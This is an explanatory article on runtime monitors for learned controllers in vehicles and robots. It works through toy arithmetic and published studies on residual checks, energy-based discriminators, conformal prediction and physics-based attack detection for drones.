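# Runtime monitors that check sensor readings against actuator commands in learned controllers

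## The control loop and its two mappings

A runtime monitor is software that watches a machine while it works and raises an alarm when the machine stops behaving as it should. Some monitors watch machines with a learned controller. A controller turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators, the motors and valves that move things. A learned controller does this with a model, usually a neural network, that its developers trained on examples instead of writing out as a formula. In a vehicle, for example, the controller turns a camera frame into a steering angle, the vehicle moves, and the camera records a new frame. This loop repeats, often many times a second.

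The plant consists of the actuators, the body of the machine, its surroundings, and the sensors. Some engineers use the word more narrowly. For example, in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) apply it only to the physical process and count actuators and sensors separately. The broader definition suits a monitor that records only the commands going into the plant and the readings coming out.

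Those two signals allow two tests. The sensor-to-command check tests whether the current readings warrant the controller's command. The command-to-sensor check tests whether the readings that follow are those the command should have produced. The second is more familiar because people do it all the time. Urbina and colleagues give the example of an operator opening the intake valve of a tank. The water level should rise, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the control, the actuator or the sensor. *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) applies both tests to one learned controller, which steered a small ground vehicle by camera at New York University.

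### A toy vehicle

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on an imaginary vehicle that drives along a corridor and has a single reading: its lateral offset y, the distance in metres from the centreline. It also has a single command, u. Each unit of u shifts the vehicle half a metre sideways before the next reading, so the plant is

y(next) = y + 0.5u

and the controller, which should bring the vehicle back to the centreline, is

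u = −0.8y.

At y = 1 the command is −0.8 and the next offset is 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.6. The next command is −0.48, and the offset falls to 0.36. As long as both formulas hold, each offset is 60 per cent of the previous one.

Real learned controllers differ from this one in two ways that matter to a monitor. Nobody can write down their formula, and many have a memory. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for instance, describes a controller whose command depends on the whole history of readings and earlier commands, so the same camera frame can correctly lead to different commands at different times.

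### What "valid" means

To test a mapping, a monitor compares it with its own version of that mapping, called the reference model. Urbina and colleagues describe two ways to get one. Developers can derive it from physical equations, such as Newton's laws or fluid dynamics, or fit it to recorded inputs and outputs, which control engineers call system identification. For the toy vehicle, the two formulas above serve as reference models. For a camera-steered vehicle, developers have to learn at least the first mapping from data.

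They learn it from nominal data, which are recordings of correct operation. Patel and colleagues used two datasets. For the indoor set, a person drove the team's vehicle along a corridor while the lighting and obstacles changed. The outdoor set was a public collection from the online school Udacity, which covers highways and residential roads in clear daytime weather. The surgical-robot monitor uses successful runs as its standard, so its alarm means that the robot has deviated from those runs.

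So a mapping is valid when it behaves as it did in the nominal data, or as a physical model predicts. This is a narrower property than safety. Suppose there is a box on the corridor floor, 0.5 metres from the centreline, and the toy vehicle has no sensor that can detect it. At y = 1 the controller correctly commands −0.8, and the steering correctly moves the vehicle to 0.6. On the next step the vehicle hits the box, even though both mappings were valid throughout.

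A command can also be safe but invalid. A command of −1 at y = 1 would take the vehicle to 0.5, returning it towards the centre a little faster. This is harmless in an empty corridor, but it doesn't match the reference model. A good driver who swerves in a way that nobody did in the recordings would trigger the same alarm. Validity is useful because a monitor can measure it without a list of everything that might go wrong, and nobody has such a list for a machine that works from camera images.

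### One fault in each mapping

The measure is the residual, the observed value minus the value the reference model predicts. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) defines it as r = y − ŷ, where ŷ is the prediction, and states that it is ideally zero when there is no fault.

The first case is a controller fault. The vehicle is at y = 1, and glare on the lens causes the network that estimates the steering to command −0.2 instead of −0.8. The residual of the sensor-to-command check is −0.2 − (−0.8) = 0.6. The plant executes the command correctly, and the vehicle moves to 0.9. The command-to-sensor check also predicts 0.9, because it uses the command the controller actually sent, so its residual is zero.

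If the controller is unchanged but the floor is slippery, the vehicle shifts sideways by only half the usual amount. The controller reads y = 1 and sends −0.8, which is correct. The reference model of the plant predicts 0.6, but the vehicle gets only to 0.8, so the residual is 0.2.

| At y = 1 | Command sent | Command expected | Command residual | Next offset expected | Next offset observed | Offset residual |
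|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Controller fault | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Plant fault | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the next step on the slippery floor, the vehicle starts at 0.8 and the controller commands −0.64. The model predicts 0.48, but the vehicle arrives at 0.64, so the residual is now 0.16. The offset is still shrinking, only more slowly than before, and an onlooker would see a vehicle returning to the middle of the corridor. Feedback generally hides damage in this way, because a controller that keeps correcting also corrects for the damage. The residual shows the damage on the first step, whereas an onlooker would not notice it until a tight bend demands steering that the vehicle no longer has.

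Urbina and colleagues sort faults by where in the loop a signal goes wrong. The action on the physical process may differ from the command, the sensors may misreport the physical state, or the controller may send a command that its control law does not give for the readings. The first two change the command-to-sensor mapping, and the third changes the sensor-to-command mapping.

In practice, residuals are never exactly zero because sensors are noisy and reference models are approximate, so a monitor needs a threshold. A residual of 0.2 metres is much more significant on a smooth floor than on gravel.

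### Three other kinds of monitor

Several common monitors look similar from outside but compare different things.

Novelty detectors, also known as out-of-distribution detectors, check only the readings and raise an alarm when these are unlike the training data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, discusses monitors of this general kind as a way to establish that operating conditions match training conditions. It describes their reliability as not guaranteed at the time. Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some faults. Suppose the recordings cover offsets up to 2 metres, and a software error flips the sign of the toy controller, so that at y = 1 it commands +0.8. The vehicle moves to 1.4, then 1.96, then about 2.74. Only the last of these readings is novel, but the sensor-to-command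 check has a residual of 1.6 at the first command.

A novelty detector has the advantage over a reference model on inputs where the reference model also lacks data. Suppose the vehicle is at y = 3, a metre beyond anything in the recordings. The controller extends its straight line and commands −2.4. A reference model trained on the same recordings may well extend the same line and expect −2.4. Their agreement is then very weak evidence that the command is correct, since neither has any data there. The novelty detector raises an alarm because y = 3 is outside the recorded range.

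Leaving the commands out also has a practical advantage. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that receives only the task instruction and the camera images, so it can supervise many kinds of robot software without access to the controller. However, it cannot directly check whether a particular command fitted the images.

A range limit on commands is an even simpler check, which rejects any u outside, say, −1 to 1. The glare fault passes this check because its command, −0.2, is within the limits. That command is wrong at y = 1, but only a check that uses the reading can detect the error. At y = 1.5, the controller commands −1.2, as its mapping specifies, so both residuals are zero, but the range limit rejects the command. If the nominal recordings come from driving at walking pace and the vehicle now travels fast enough that any command above 1 in magnitude would tip it over, the range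 limit prevents an accident that the consistency checks would have allowed.

The third kind tests a stated safety rule. In the monitoring architecture of Urbina and colleagues, a safety check predicts the future state of the plant and raises an alarm if that state would break a limit, such as a maximum pressure in a tank. They describe two examples. C2, designed by McLaughlin, intercepts every control signal from operators and embedded controllers and checks whether it would violate a safety condition, regardless of whether the controller computed it correctly. The other, by Carcano and colleagues, measures how far the current readings are from a known critical state and raises an alarm as the system gets close. Urbina and colleagues criticize the second design for ignoring how fast the plant can move. A power grid can reach a critical state almost immediately, while bacteria in an anaerobic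 reactor may take days.

A safety monitor might require the toy vehicle's offset to stay below 2 metres. On the slippery floor, the offset goes from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, well within the limit, so this monitor doesn't detect that the steering has lost half its effect. The command-to-sensor check detects the loss at once. With the box on the corridor floor, both mappings are valid, so the command-to-sensor check finds no fault, and only a monitor with a rule about obstacles and some way of locating them would stop the vehicle in time. The two kinds of monitor can share most of their machinery, since both may start from the same prediction of where the plant will go next. The safety check compares that prediction with a limit, and the command-to-sensor check compares it with the next reading.

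### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have long compared machines with models of those machines. An early example is Beard (1971), *Failure accomodation in linear systems through self-reorganization*, a doctoral thesis in aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covers filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures, and statistical tests on "innovations", the filter-theory term for the differences between predicted and actual measurements. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, state that every method of failure detection relies, explicitly or implicitly, on redundancy, meaning relations that should hold among the measured variables. Both consistency checks use such relations, one between readings and the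 command, and the other between the command and later readings.

This early work dealt with broken parts and accidents. Security researchers took it up because an attacker on an industrial network can send false commands or readings that look like normal traffic, while the physics of the plant is harder to fake. In *Cybersecurity for Control Systems*, Khorrami, Krishnamurthy and Karri (2016) argued for monitoring attacks in real time from a "process-aware" perspective, which considers the physical process under control as well as the computers. The same year, Urbina and colleagues drew a detection scheme with separate checks on the controller, predictions and safety side by side. They treated the controller check as the easy part. The monitor runs a second copy of the control algorithm and checks whether it gives the same command.

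Checking against a second copy of the controller works when the control law is a short program and the fault comes from the machine that runs it or from tampering. With a neural network, the fault may well be in the function the network has learned, and a second copy would repeat it. The reference then has to come from somewhere else. Delseny and colleagues explain that this is difficult because engineers mostly use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, and because it is hard to show that two learned solutions are independent. Patel and colleagues trained a separate network to judge whether a steering command suits a camera frame, and paired it with a network that predicts the next frame from past frames and steering commands. They cite the 2016 paper by Khorrami and colleagues, which shares two authors with theirs, as a source for their framework.

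Eight years later, the second half of that pair has reappeared in robotics under other names. Robotics papers call the controller a policy and the command an action. They also use the term world model, which *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines as a learned model that predicts the next observation or state under candidate actions. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that commit to a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, before planning again. While the robot carries out the chunk, the monitor compares features of each new camera observation with the features its world model predicted for the committed actions. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists this monitor and the surgical one among several recent systems that make predictions during execution.

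Some of the new monitors use a similar predictor for a different purpose. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) object that existing monitors commonly estimate risk from current observations or from signals inside the policy, without explicitly predicting the outcome of a proposed action. Their system predicts that outcome, but they train it on both failed and successful runs to estimate how likely failure is. A consistency check needs no examples of failure, so it can respond to a fault that nobody has recorded, though its alarm alone doesn't indicate how much harm the fault will do.

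## Checking that the command fits the readings

Patel and colleagues check a steering command against the camera frame with a neural network. The network takes a frame x and a command u and outputs a number, D(u, x), which they call the energy. The energy is low when the command suits the frame and high when it doesn't. To compute it, the network scales the frame to 128 by 128 pixels, passes it through six layers of image filters, and combines the resulting features with the command.

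### Training with wrong commands

Recordings of good driving contain only correct commands, and a network trained on these alone could give low energy to every command. Patel and colleagues therefore also train it on wrong commands from a second network, the generator G, which takes the frame and random noise z and outputs a steering command. The two networks form a generative adversarial network, in which the generator produces fakes and the discriminator, here the network that outputs the energy, learns to tell them from real examples.

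Training adjusts the discriminator to make its loss as small as possible:

L = D(u, x) + max(0, m − D(G(z), x))

In the first term, u is the command the human driver gave on frame x, so the loss shrinks as the energy of this correct command falls. The second term shrinks as the energy of the generated command rises, until that energy reaches m, a positive number called the margin. In an invented example with m = 1, if the correct command has energy 0.3 and the generated one 0.4, the loss is 0.3 + (1 − 0.4) = 0.9. Later in training the energies might be 0.05 and 1.2, which makes the second term zero and the loss 0.05. Without the margin, the network could keep reducing its loss indefinitely by raising the energy of wrong commands, even if it barely lowered the energy of correct ones.

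The generator's loss, D(G(z), x), is the energy of the command it produced, so it learns to produce commands that the discriminator scores as correct. Its early commands are crude and easy to reject. As they improve, the discriminator has to make finer distinctions. After training, Patel and colleagues use only the discriminator, since the generator was there to supply wrong commands.

Because a generator network produces the wrong commands, the monitor can be trained without crashing a vehicle. But if the generator ends up producing only commands that are nearly right, the discriminator gets little further training on wildly wrong ones, which matter most for safety.

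Developers can also directly choose which wrong commands to train on. Antonelo, Couto and Möller (2025), in *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*, drive a simulated car with an energy function trained on 1,024 wrong commands for each recorded one. The method they started from draws the wrong commands at random from the whole range of possible commands. They instead add a little noise to commands the expert gave at other moments, so most of the wrong commands are ones a driver might give in another situation. They report that this version did better in their urban driving tasks.

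### One scan, with invented numbers

For each new frame, the 2018 monitor computes the energy of N evenly spaced steering values and finds the one with the lowest energy. If the controller's command differs from that value by more than the threshold, the monitor counts it as an anomaly.

Suppose the frame shows a right-hand bend, positive values steer right, and the threshold is 0.15. All the numbers in this scan are made up:

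| Steering value | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The lowest energy is at 0.2. If the controller commands 0.26, the distance is 0.06 and the monitor raises no alarm. If it commands 0, which would take the vehicle straight ahead into the outer wall, the distance is 0.2 and the monitor raises an alarm.

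The spacing of the tested values limits how precisely the bottom of the curve can be located. It may lie at 0.24, between two of those values, so a monitor with a threshold much below 0.05 would respond to the spacing as well as to the controller.

A more serious weakness is that the rule uses the position of the lowest point and ignores its height. Suppose the corridor lights fail and the energies on a nearly black frame all lie between 0.68 and 0.72, with the lowest at −0.3 by chance. A controller that sensibly steers straight would then trigger an alarm, while one that steers left at −0.3 would not. Even the lowest energy is high, so no command fits this frame well, and a monitor could raise a separate alarm for that. Still, the distance rule's threshold is in units of steering, so an engineer can judge whether 0.15 is a lot.

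### Two staged crashes

To test the monitor, Patel and colleagues had a person override the controller of their indoor vehicle and drive it into a wall. The driver either kept going straight where the vehicle had to turn right (the late right turn) or steered left where it had to go straight (the early left turn). The team then gave the driver's commands to the monitor as if the controller had produced them.

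They published the results as plots. For each crash, they show four frames with their energy curves, and in the last two frames the command is far from the lowest point. Another plot follows the late right turn over time and marks when the distance exceeds the threshold. For correct driving, they show indoor and outdoor frames held out of training, with the vehicle turning left, turning right and going straight. In these frames, the lowest point is close to the human driver's command.

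The 2018 paper gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Its plots are good evidence that a network can learn an energy curve with its lowest point in roughly the right place, and that large steering errors then stand out. They don't show how often the alarm would go off during an hour of correct driving, which matters because a monitor that stops a vehicle every few minutes when it is driving correctly is useless. Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2020) published a journal version, *Learning-Based Real-Time Process-Aware Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*, in IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles.

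The staged faults were also probably easier to detect than natural ones. A person created them by replacing the command in a corridor that was in the discriminator's training data. Without such intervention, a learned controller is more likely to err on unfamiliar frames, where the discriminator also lacks data.

### A junction with two correct turns

Suppose the vehicle reaches a T-junction with a wall straight ahead, where left and right turns are both correct. The driver turned left in half the recordings, with a command of −0.3, and right in the other half, with a command of 0.3. The shape of the energy curve determines whether the monitor can handle this case, and the 2018 paper describes the discriminator in two ways that lead to different shapes.

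In one description, the discriminator is a network that maps the frame and the command to a number. Nothing restricts how that number varies with the command, so it can have two minima, one at each correct turn. Antonelo and colleagues provide evidence that this works in practice. They trained their energy function on about 36 minutes of driving in one town of the CARLA simulator, then let it drive in another town without a route to follow. The learned energy represented several actions for the same situation. However, its input was a clean overhead map generated by the simulator, which shows a junction much more clearly than a camera frame does.

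In the other description, the discriminator's output is the mean squared error between the command and a steering prediction that it makes from the frame. Writing that prediction as f(x), the energy is

D(u, x) = (u − f(x))²

This is a parabola, and it has one lowest point, at f(x). Consider what the first term of the loss does with it at the junction. The average energy of the recorded commands is

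½(−0.3 − f)² + ½(0.3 − f)² = f² + 0.09

which is smallest at f = 0. The lowest-energy command is therefore straight ahead into the wall. With a threshold of 0.15, both correct turns trigger an alarm and the crash does not. The second term of the loss may shift f, but it can't give a parabola a second valley. On this reading the scan is also unnecessary, because the monitor already has f(x) and could just subtract it from the controller's command.

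Averaging of this kind is a known problem in imitation learning, where a controller learns by copying recorded commands. Antonelo and colleagues describe it for driving, where a controller that has seen both left and right turns may go straight. This problem was one reason researchers first tried energy functions as controllers.

The 2018 alarm rule can reject a correct turn even when the energy curve has two valleys. Suppose the energy is 0.05 at −0.3 (left), 0.95 at 0 and 0.07 at 0.3 (right). The lowest point is the left turn. A controller that turns right is 0.6 away from it, four times the threshold, so the monitor rejects a correct turn because of a 0.02 difference in energy. On the next frame the right valley may be the lower one, and a left turn would then trigger the alarm.

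A better rule for this case is to check the command's own energy. With a limit of 0.2, both turns pass at 0.05 and 0.07, and the wall fails at 0.95. This rule needs one evaluation of the network per frame, while the scan needs N. The difference hardly matters for a single steering value, but for a robot arm with seven joints, a scan with 15 values per joint would need about 171 million evaluations. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), which recast imitation learning as training an energy function, lists extra computation as a main limitation of the approach, partly because the controller must search for a low-energy command each time it acts. A monitor that scores only the command it receives doesn't need this search.

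The drawback is that energy has no natural unit, so developers have to set the limit from recordings. An energy of 0.2 may be low on one frame and high on another.

Giving the monitor the route direction would also solve the problem at this junction. The 2018 discriminator receives only the camera frame. If the controller also has a map that shows a right turn, the monitor can't determine from the frame alone whether the command should be left or right. The same problem occurs when the controller uses a laser scanner or earlier frames that the monitor doesn't receive. A monitor without these inputs can accept every command that might be correct, but then it will also accept a left turn when the route goes right.

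### A set of acceptable commands

A monitor can also list every command that is plausible for the current readings. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) applies this to recordings of a robot that follows the walls of a room using 24 ultrasound sensors. The robot has four possible commands: move forward, turn slightly left, turn slightly right, and turn sharply right.

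For each new reading, the monitor scores how badly each of the four commands fits, for example by counting the similar recorded readings that came with a different command. It then calculates what fraction of held-out recordings fit as badly or worse, and keeps the command if that fraction is above a chosen level, ε. This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting such thresholds. If one command remains, the monitor accepts it. If several remain, it rejects the reading and raises an alarm. If none remain, the reading may be unlike anything in the recordings.

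Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, report how this works out on the same robot data. These are the results for one of their better versions, which compares each reading with the average recorded reading for each command:

| ε | Correct command missing from the list | More than one command on the list |
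|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 45.8% |
| 0.02 | 1.5% | 13.4% |
| 0.062 | 7.1% | 0% |

The strictest setting almost never loses the correct command, but nearly half the readings would cause an alarm, or about four alarms a second at the robot's rate of nine readings a second. At the loosest setting these alarms disappear, but the monitor misjudges one reading in fourteen.

At the T-junction, the ideal list contains left and right, and this monitor would raise an alarm. The alarm suits Boursinos and Koutsoukos's purpose, because each recorded reading has exactly one correct command and a list of two doesn't identify it. A monitor that supervises a separate controller could instead raise an alarm only when the controller's command is missing from the list. It would then accept either turn but raise an alarm at a command to drive into the wall. Boursinos and Koutsoukos name the use of longer lists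 as an open question. One difficulty is that a list of two looks the same whether both commands are correct or only one is.

The two versions also differ in how independent they are of the controller. In 2020, Boursinos and Koutsoukos measured how similar readings were in the second-to-last layer of the network they were monitoring. If that network does not distinguish two situations, the monitor is likely to miss the difference too. In 2021, they trained networks specifically to place readings with the same command close together.

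Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a monitor that falls between this kind of check and a novelty detector. It tries to reconstruct the camera frame and treats a large error as a sign that the frame is unfamiliar. It weights the error by how much each part of the frame affects the controller's output, so an odd cloud counts for less than an odd lane marking. Like any novelty detector, it does not check the command itself.

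### Robot policies with many valid actions

Robot arms often face the junction problem. A robot can pick up a mug by the handle or by the rim, but a hand that aims halfway between may grasp nothing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about grasps and describes several ways current policies avoid blending the alternatives. Many policies turn random noise into an action, so the same camera image can lead to a different valid action each time. A monitor with one expected action per image would raise an alarm whenever the policy produced another valid one.

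*EBGAN-MDN* (2025) describes a training scheme close to that of Patel and colleagues, with an energy-based discriminator and a margin loss, but its developers want the generator rather than the discriminator. The generator becomes the policy, and it outputs a mixture of bell curves so that it can represent several good actions at once.

Some newer monitors compare the policy's candidate actions with one another. *SentryVLA* (2026) works with vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. It has the policy generate several candidate action chunks for the same observation, predicts each one's risk of deviating from good execution, and picks the one with the lowest risk. A separate monitor checks whether the policy's internal state is still within its normal range. This check covers the case in which all the candidates are bad and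 choosing the best one wouldn't help much. That case resembles the nearly black corridor frame, where even the lowest energy is high.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called STAC, which compares the distribution of actions that the policy would generate at one moment with the distribution it would generate a little later. If the two differ a lot, the policy is probably failing. Because STAC compares whole distributions, it can tolerate a policy that might grasp a mug in either of two good ways, as long as both remain in the distribution. STAC also needs tuning, because in fast-changing or unpredictable surroundings the distributions differ a lot even when nothing is wrong. The suggested remedy is to compare moments that are closer together. STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong, such as one that keeps reaching for the wrong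 mug, because its successive plans agree.

The monitor by Liu and colleagues predicts the outcome of a proposed action, so it does not need an expected action for comparison. At the T-junction, it would ideally assign a low risk of failure to either turn and a high risk to heading into the wall. This is an advantage over comparing the command with a single expected one, provided the training runs include enough failures.

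### A second controller as the reference

The most direct check is to compare the command with the output of another complete driving system. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) paired the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot with their own neural network, which predicts a steering angle from a forward-facing camera. They trained the network on samples from 420 hours of driving with Autopilot in control. If the parabola interpretation of the 2018 discriminator is right, Patel and colleagues' monitor closely resembles this design, except that it learns from a human driver instead of Autopilot.

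To compare the two steering angles, Fridman and colleagues limit both to between −10 and 10 degrees, rescale them to the range −1 to 1, and add up the differences over one second (30 video frames). A total above 10 counts as disagreement. This threshold is equivalent to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees.

They tested whether disagreement predicts disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or Autopilot hands back control. For one-second windows, the method predicted with 90.4 per cent accuracy whether a disengagement would follow within five seconds. It requires no information about how Autopilot works. They also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it warned the driver on a screen in under 200 milliseconds.

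But the accuracy applies to windows drawn evenly from periods with and without a disengagement, and on the road most periods have none. The dataset contains 6,500 disengagements, and the test counts six seconds around each. If all of them fall within the 420 hours, these periods make up about 2.6 per cent of the driving, or 26 windows in every 1,000. With an error rate of 9.6 per cent on both kinds of window, the monitor would flag about 24 of those 26 and 94 of the other 974, so roughly four alarms in five would come without a disengagement. Some of those alarms would reflect real difficulties that the driver let pass, and some disengagements have nothing to do with difficulty, such as when a driver wants to leave the motorway.

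The second system here was not a better driver than the first. It learned from Autopilot, so it can be expected to share any bad habit that Autopilot shows consistently. Fridman and colleagues also ran an experiment on image classification, where the correct answers are known, that shows fairly clearly what such a reference can add. ResNet-50, the network under supervision, was wrong on 25.2 per cent of the test images, and VGG-16, the reference, was wrong on 29.0 per cent. The two networks disagreed on 23.3 per cent.

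ResNet was wrong in 62.4 per cent of those disagreements, which exposed 57.6 per cent of all its errors. If a person who is always right settles every disagreement, the error rate falls from 25.2 to 10.7 per cent. If the person checks the same number of images at random, it falls only to 19.3 per cent. So a reference that is less reliable than the controller can still expose more than half of the controller's mistakes. Agreement is also informative, because ResNet is wrong on about 14 per cent of the images where the two networks agree, compared with 25.2 per cent overall.

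How many faults the monitor catches depends on how often the controller and the reference make the same mistake. Suppose a steering controller is wrong on 20 frames in 1,000 and the reference is wrong on 50. If they are never wrong on the same frame, the monitor raises 70 alarms and catches all 20 faults. If the reference gives the same wrong command on 15 of the controller's 20 bad frames, the monitor raises only 40 alarms but catches just 5 faults. Errors that only the reference makes cause false alarms, which are a nuisance, while shared errors cause missed faults. A developer who can't reduce both might reasonably accept a less accurate reference if it shares fewer errors with the controller.

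Most of the benefit in the image experiment also came from the person who settled the disagreements. If the system had taken VGG's answer whenever the two networks differed, its error would have been VGG's own 29.0 per cent, higher than with no monitor. Combining the two networks' outputs gave 24.4 per cent, hardly better than ResNet alone. When equally fallible controllers disagree, there is good reason to distrust the current command but little reason to replace it with the other one. In a vehicle with no attentive driver, the response to a disagreement has to be safe whichever controller is wrong, as slowing down often is.

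## Checking that the next readings fit the command

The command-to-sensor check is easier to train than the sensor-to-command check, which requires a source of wrong commands or a second controller. A moment after each command, the sensors measure its effect, so every recording that includes the commands also contains the correct answers.

Developers have to choose what the monitor predicts. It can predict a single number, such as a drone's sideways tilt, or a whole camera frame, which contains tens of thousands of numbers even for a small colour image. Some recent monitors instead predict perhaps a thousand features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the frame.

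### Physical state

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, fitted equations to drones and ground rovers that predict how each vehicle responds to its instructions. They call these equations control invariants, because they should hold whenever the vehicle operates normally. The equations have the form

x(next) = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here y is the predicted reading, such as the drone's roll angle (its sideways tilt), and u is the input. The internal state x consists of three numbers that carry the effect of earlier inputs, and A, B, C and D are fixed coefficients. For the IRIS+, a drone with four rotors, the equations for the roll angle are

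x₁(next) = 0.9884x₁ − 0.0493x₂ − 0.0242x₃ + 0.0025u

x₂(next) = 0.0025x₁ + 0.9999x₂

x₃(next) = 0.0025x₂ + x₃

y = 1.8651x₁ + 16.8655x₂ + 10.0631x₃

Suppose the drone hovers level, with all three state values at zero, and the flight plan now requires a roll of 10 degrees. After one step, x₁ is 0.025 and the predicted roll is 0.047 degrees. After two steps, the predicted roll is 0.094 degrees. If the input stays at 10, the prediction eventually settles at about 10.4 degrees. A false gyroscope signal that jumps to 40 degrees is far from this curve, which starts slowly because a real drone has inertia.

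In these equations, u is the roll angle that the navigation software requests, not the signal to the motors, so the equations describe the drone's low-level controller together with its rotors and frame. If a neural network chooses the target angle, these parts all belong to the plant, and the equations check sensor readings against the network's commands. If the network drives the motors directly, developers would have to refit the equations with the motor signals as input. Otherwise, an alarm could come from either the network or the plant.

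To find the coefficients, Choi and colleagues start from textbook equations for the type of vehicle. They add a standard controller that reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The real control software is more complicated, but they found this approximation good enough to detect attacks. Each vehicle completed 20 missions, and fitting the coefficients took less than a minute. For the IRIS+, the model's error stopped falling after about five missions. The method needs little data because the form of the equations is already known from physics.

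During operation, the model starts from the measured state and runs on its own predictions for a few seconds while the monitor accumulates the errors. The monitor then resets the model to the measured state. If it did this at every step, a false reading would carry into the next prediction. The threshold for the IRIS+ is 91. Choi and colleagues give it in degrees, but their algorithm averages squared errors, so it would be equivalent to a steady gap of about 9.5 degrees.

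They tested eleven combinations of vehicle and control software:

| Vehicle | Type | Tested as | Control software | Predicted reading | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ | Four rotors | Real | ArduCopter | Roll angle | 1.87% |
| IRIS+ | Four rotors | Real | PX4 | Roll rate | 1.01% |
| Erle-Rover | Ground rover | Real | APMrover2 | Steering rate | 0.53% |
| 3DR Solo | Four rotors | Real | Ardupilot-solo | Roll angle | 1.31% |
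| Self-built drone | Four rotors | Real | ArduCopter | Roll angle | 1.40% |
| ArduPilot hexacopter | Six rotors | Simulated | ArduCopter | Roll angle | 0.66% |
| Bebop2 | Four rotors | Simulated | Paparazzi | Roll rate | 1.23% |
| Erle-Copter | Four rotors | Simulated | ArduCopter | Roll angle | 0.55% |
| 3DR Solo | Four rotors | Simulated | PX4 | Roll rate | 2.23% |
| ARDrone2 | Four rotors | Simulated | Paparazzi | Roll rate | 1.12% |
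| ArduPilot rover | Ground rover | Simulated | APMrover2 | Steering rate | 0.94% |

Choi and colleagues imitated three types of attack by adding code to the control software, because they lacked the equipment for physical attacks. Sensor spoofing feeds the vehicle false readings, for example by playing sound at the frequency that makes a gyroscope resonate. Control signal spoofing replaces the signals to the motors. Parameter corruption changes the controller's settings in memory.

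The monitor detected every attack in 20 missions per vehicle, after 0.2 seconds on average, and raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle, or 220 normal missions in all. If the true rate were one false alarm per hundred missions, there would still be about a one in nine chance of seeing none in 220. The result is good, but it doesn't show that the monitor could run for months without a false alarm.

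The detection times depend on how quickly a fault changes the motion. When Choi and colleagues falsified the IRIS+ drone's inertial sensor readings or held one of its motor signals constant, the alarm came after 100 milliseconds. When they changed one of its control settings by a factor of six, the alarm took 1.1 seconds, because the drone first had to drift into a circle. On the rover, an attack on the steering signal took 100 milliseconds to detect, and false GPS positions took 600 milliseconds.

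These disturbances were large. In a separate test of attack strength, a "10 per cent" attack replaced the roll angle with random values between −36 and 36 degrees. A worn bearing that tilts the drone by 3 degrees would probably go unnoticed at the published threshold. However, the monitor tolerated strong winds. In a sharp turn, the errors stayed small at up to 25 metres per second, which is storm force, and rose strongly only at 30.

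The equations also fit only one configuration. When Choi and colleagues used a model of an IRIS+ drone running PX4 software to predict the behavior of the same drone running ArduCopter, the errors were substantial. A heavier payload also changes the drone's response, and Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each expected configuration.

### Camera frames

The roll angle shows only what the vehicle is doing. A camera frame also shows the corridor around it, but is much harder to predict. Patel and colleagues predict the next frame from their ground vehicle's camera using the last four frames and four steering commands, the last of which is the command under test. Each frame has 120 by 160 pixels in three colours, or 57,600 numbers.

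Researchers had already built such predictors for other purposes. Patel and colleagues cite one that predicts the screen of an Atari game from the player's actions. They also cite Deep Visual Foresight, which, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* explains, predicts pixels under different robot actions in order to plan. A planner uses such predictions to choose an action that leads to a desired frame, whereas the 2018 monitor uses them to find the action that best explains the frame it received.

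Its predictor is a neural network with four layers. Each layer makes its own prediction and passes the error upwards, so the higher layers work on what the lower ones failed to predict. The steering command enters at the top layer. In the first stage of training, the loss is

L = 0.1E − S(predicted, actual) + 0.5 S(predicted, previous)

where E is the average error across the layers and S is the structural similarity of two images. Structural similarity compares small patches of the images by brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

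The last term penalizes the network for copying the previous frame. On a slow vehicle, successive frames look almost the same, so a copy scores well without predicting anything. Suppose a copy has a similarity of 0.95 to the actual next frame, while a real prediction, slightly blurred, has 0.93. Without the last term, and with E ignored, the loss is −0.95 for the copy and −0.93 for the real prediction, so the copy has the lower loss. Suppose also that the real prediction has a similarity of 0.86 to the previous frame, while the copy has a similarity of 1. With the last term, the loss is −0.45 for the copy and −0.50 for the real prediction, so the real prediction has the lower loss. When the vehicle is standing still, however, the loss penalizes a copy even though it is correct.

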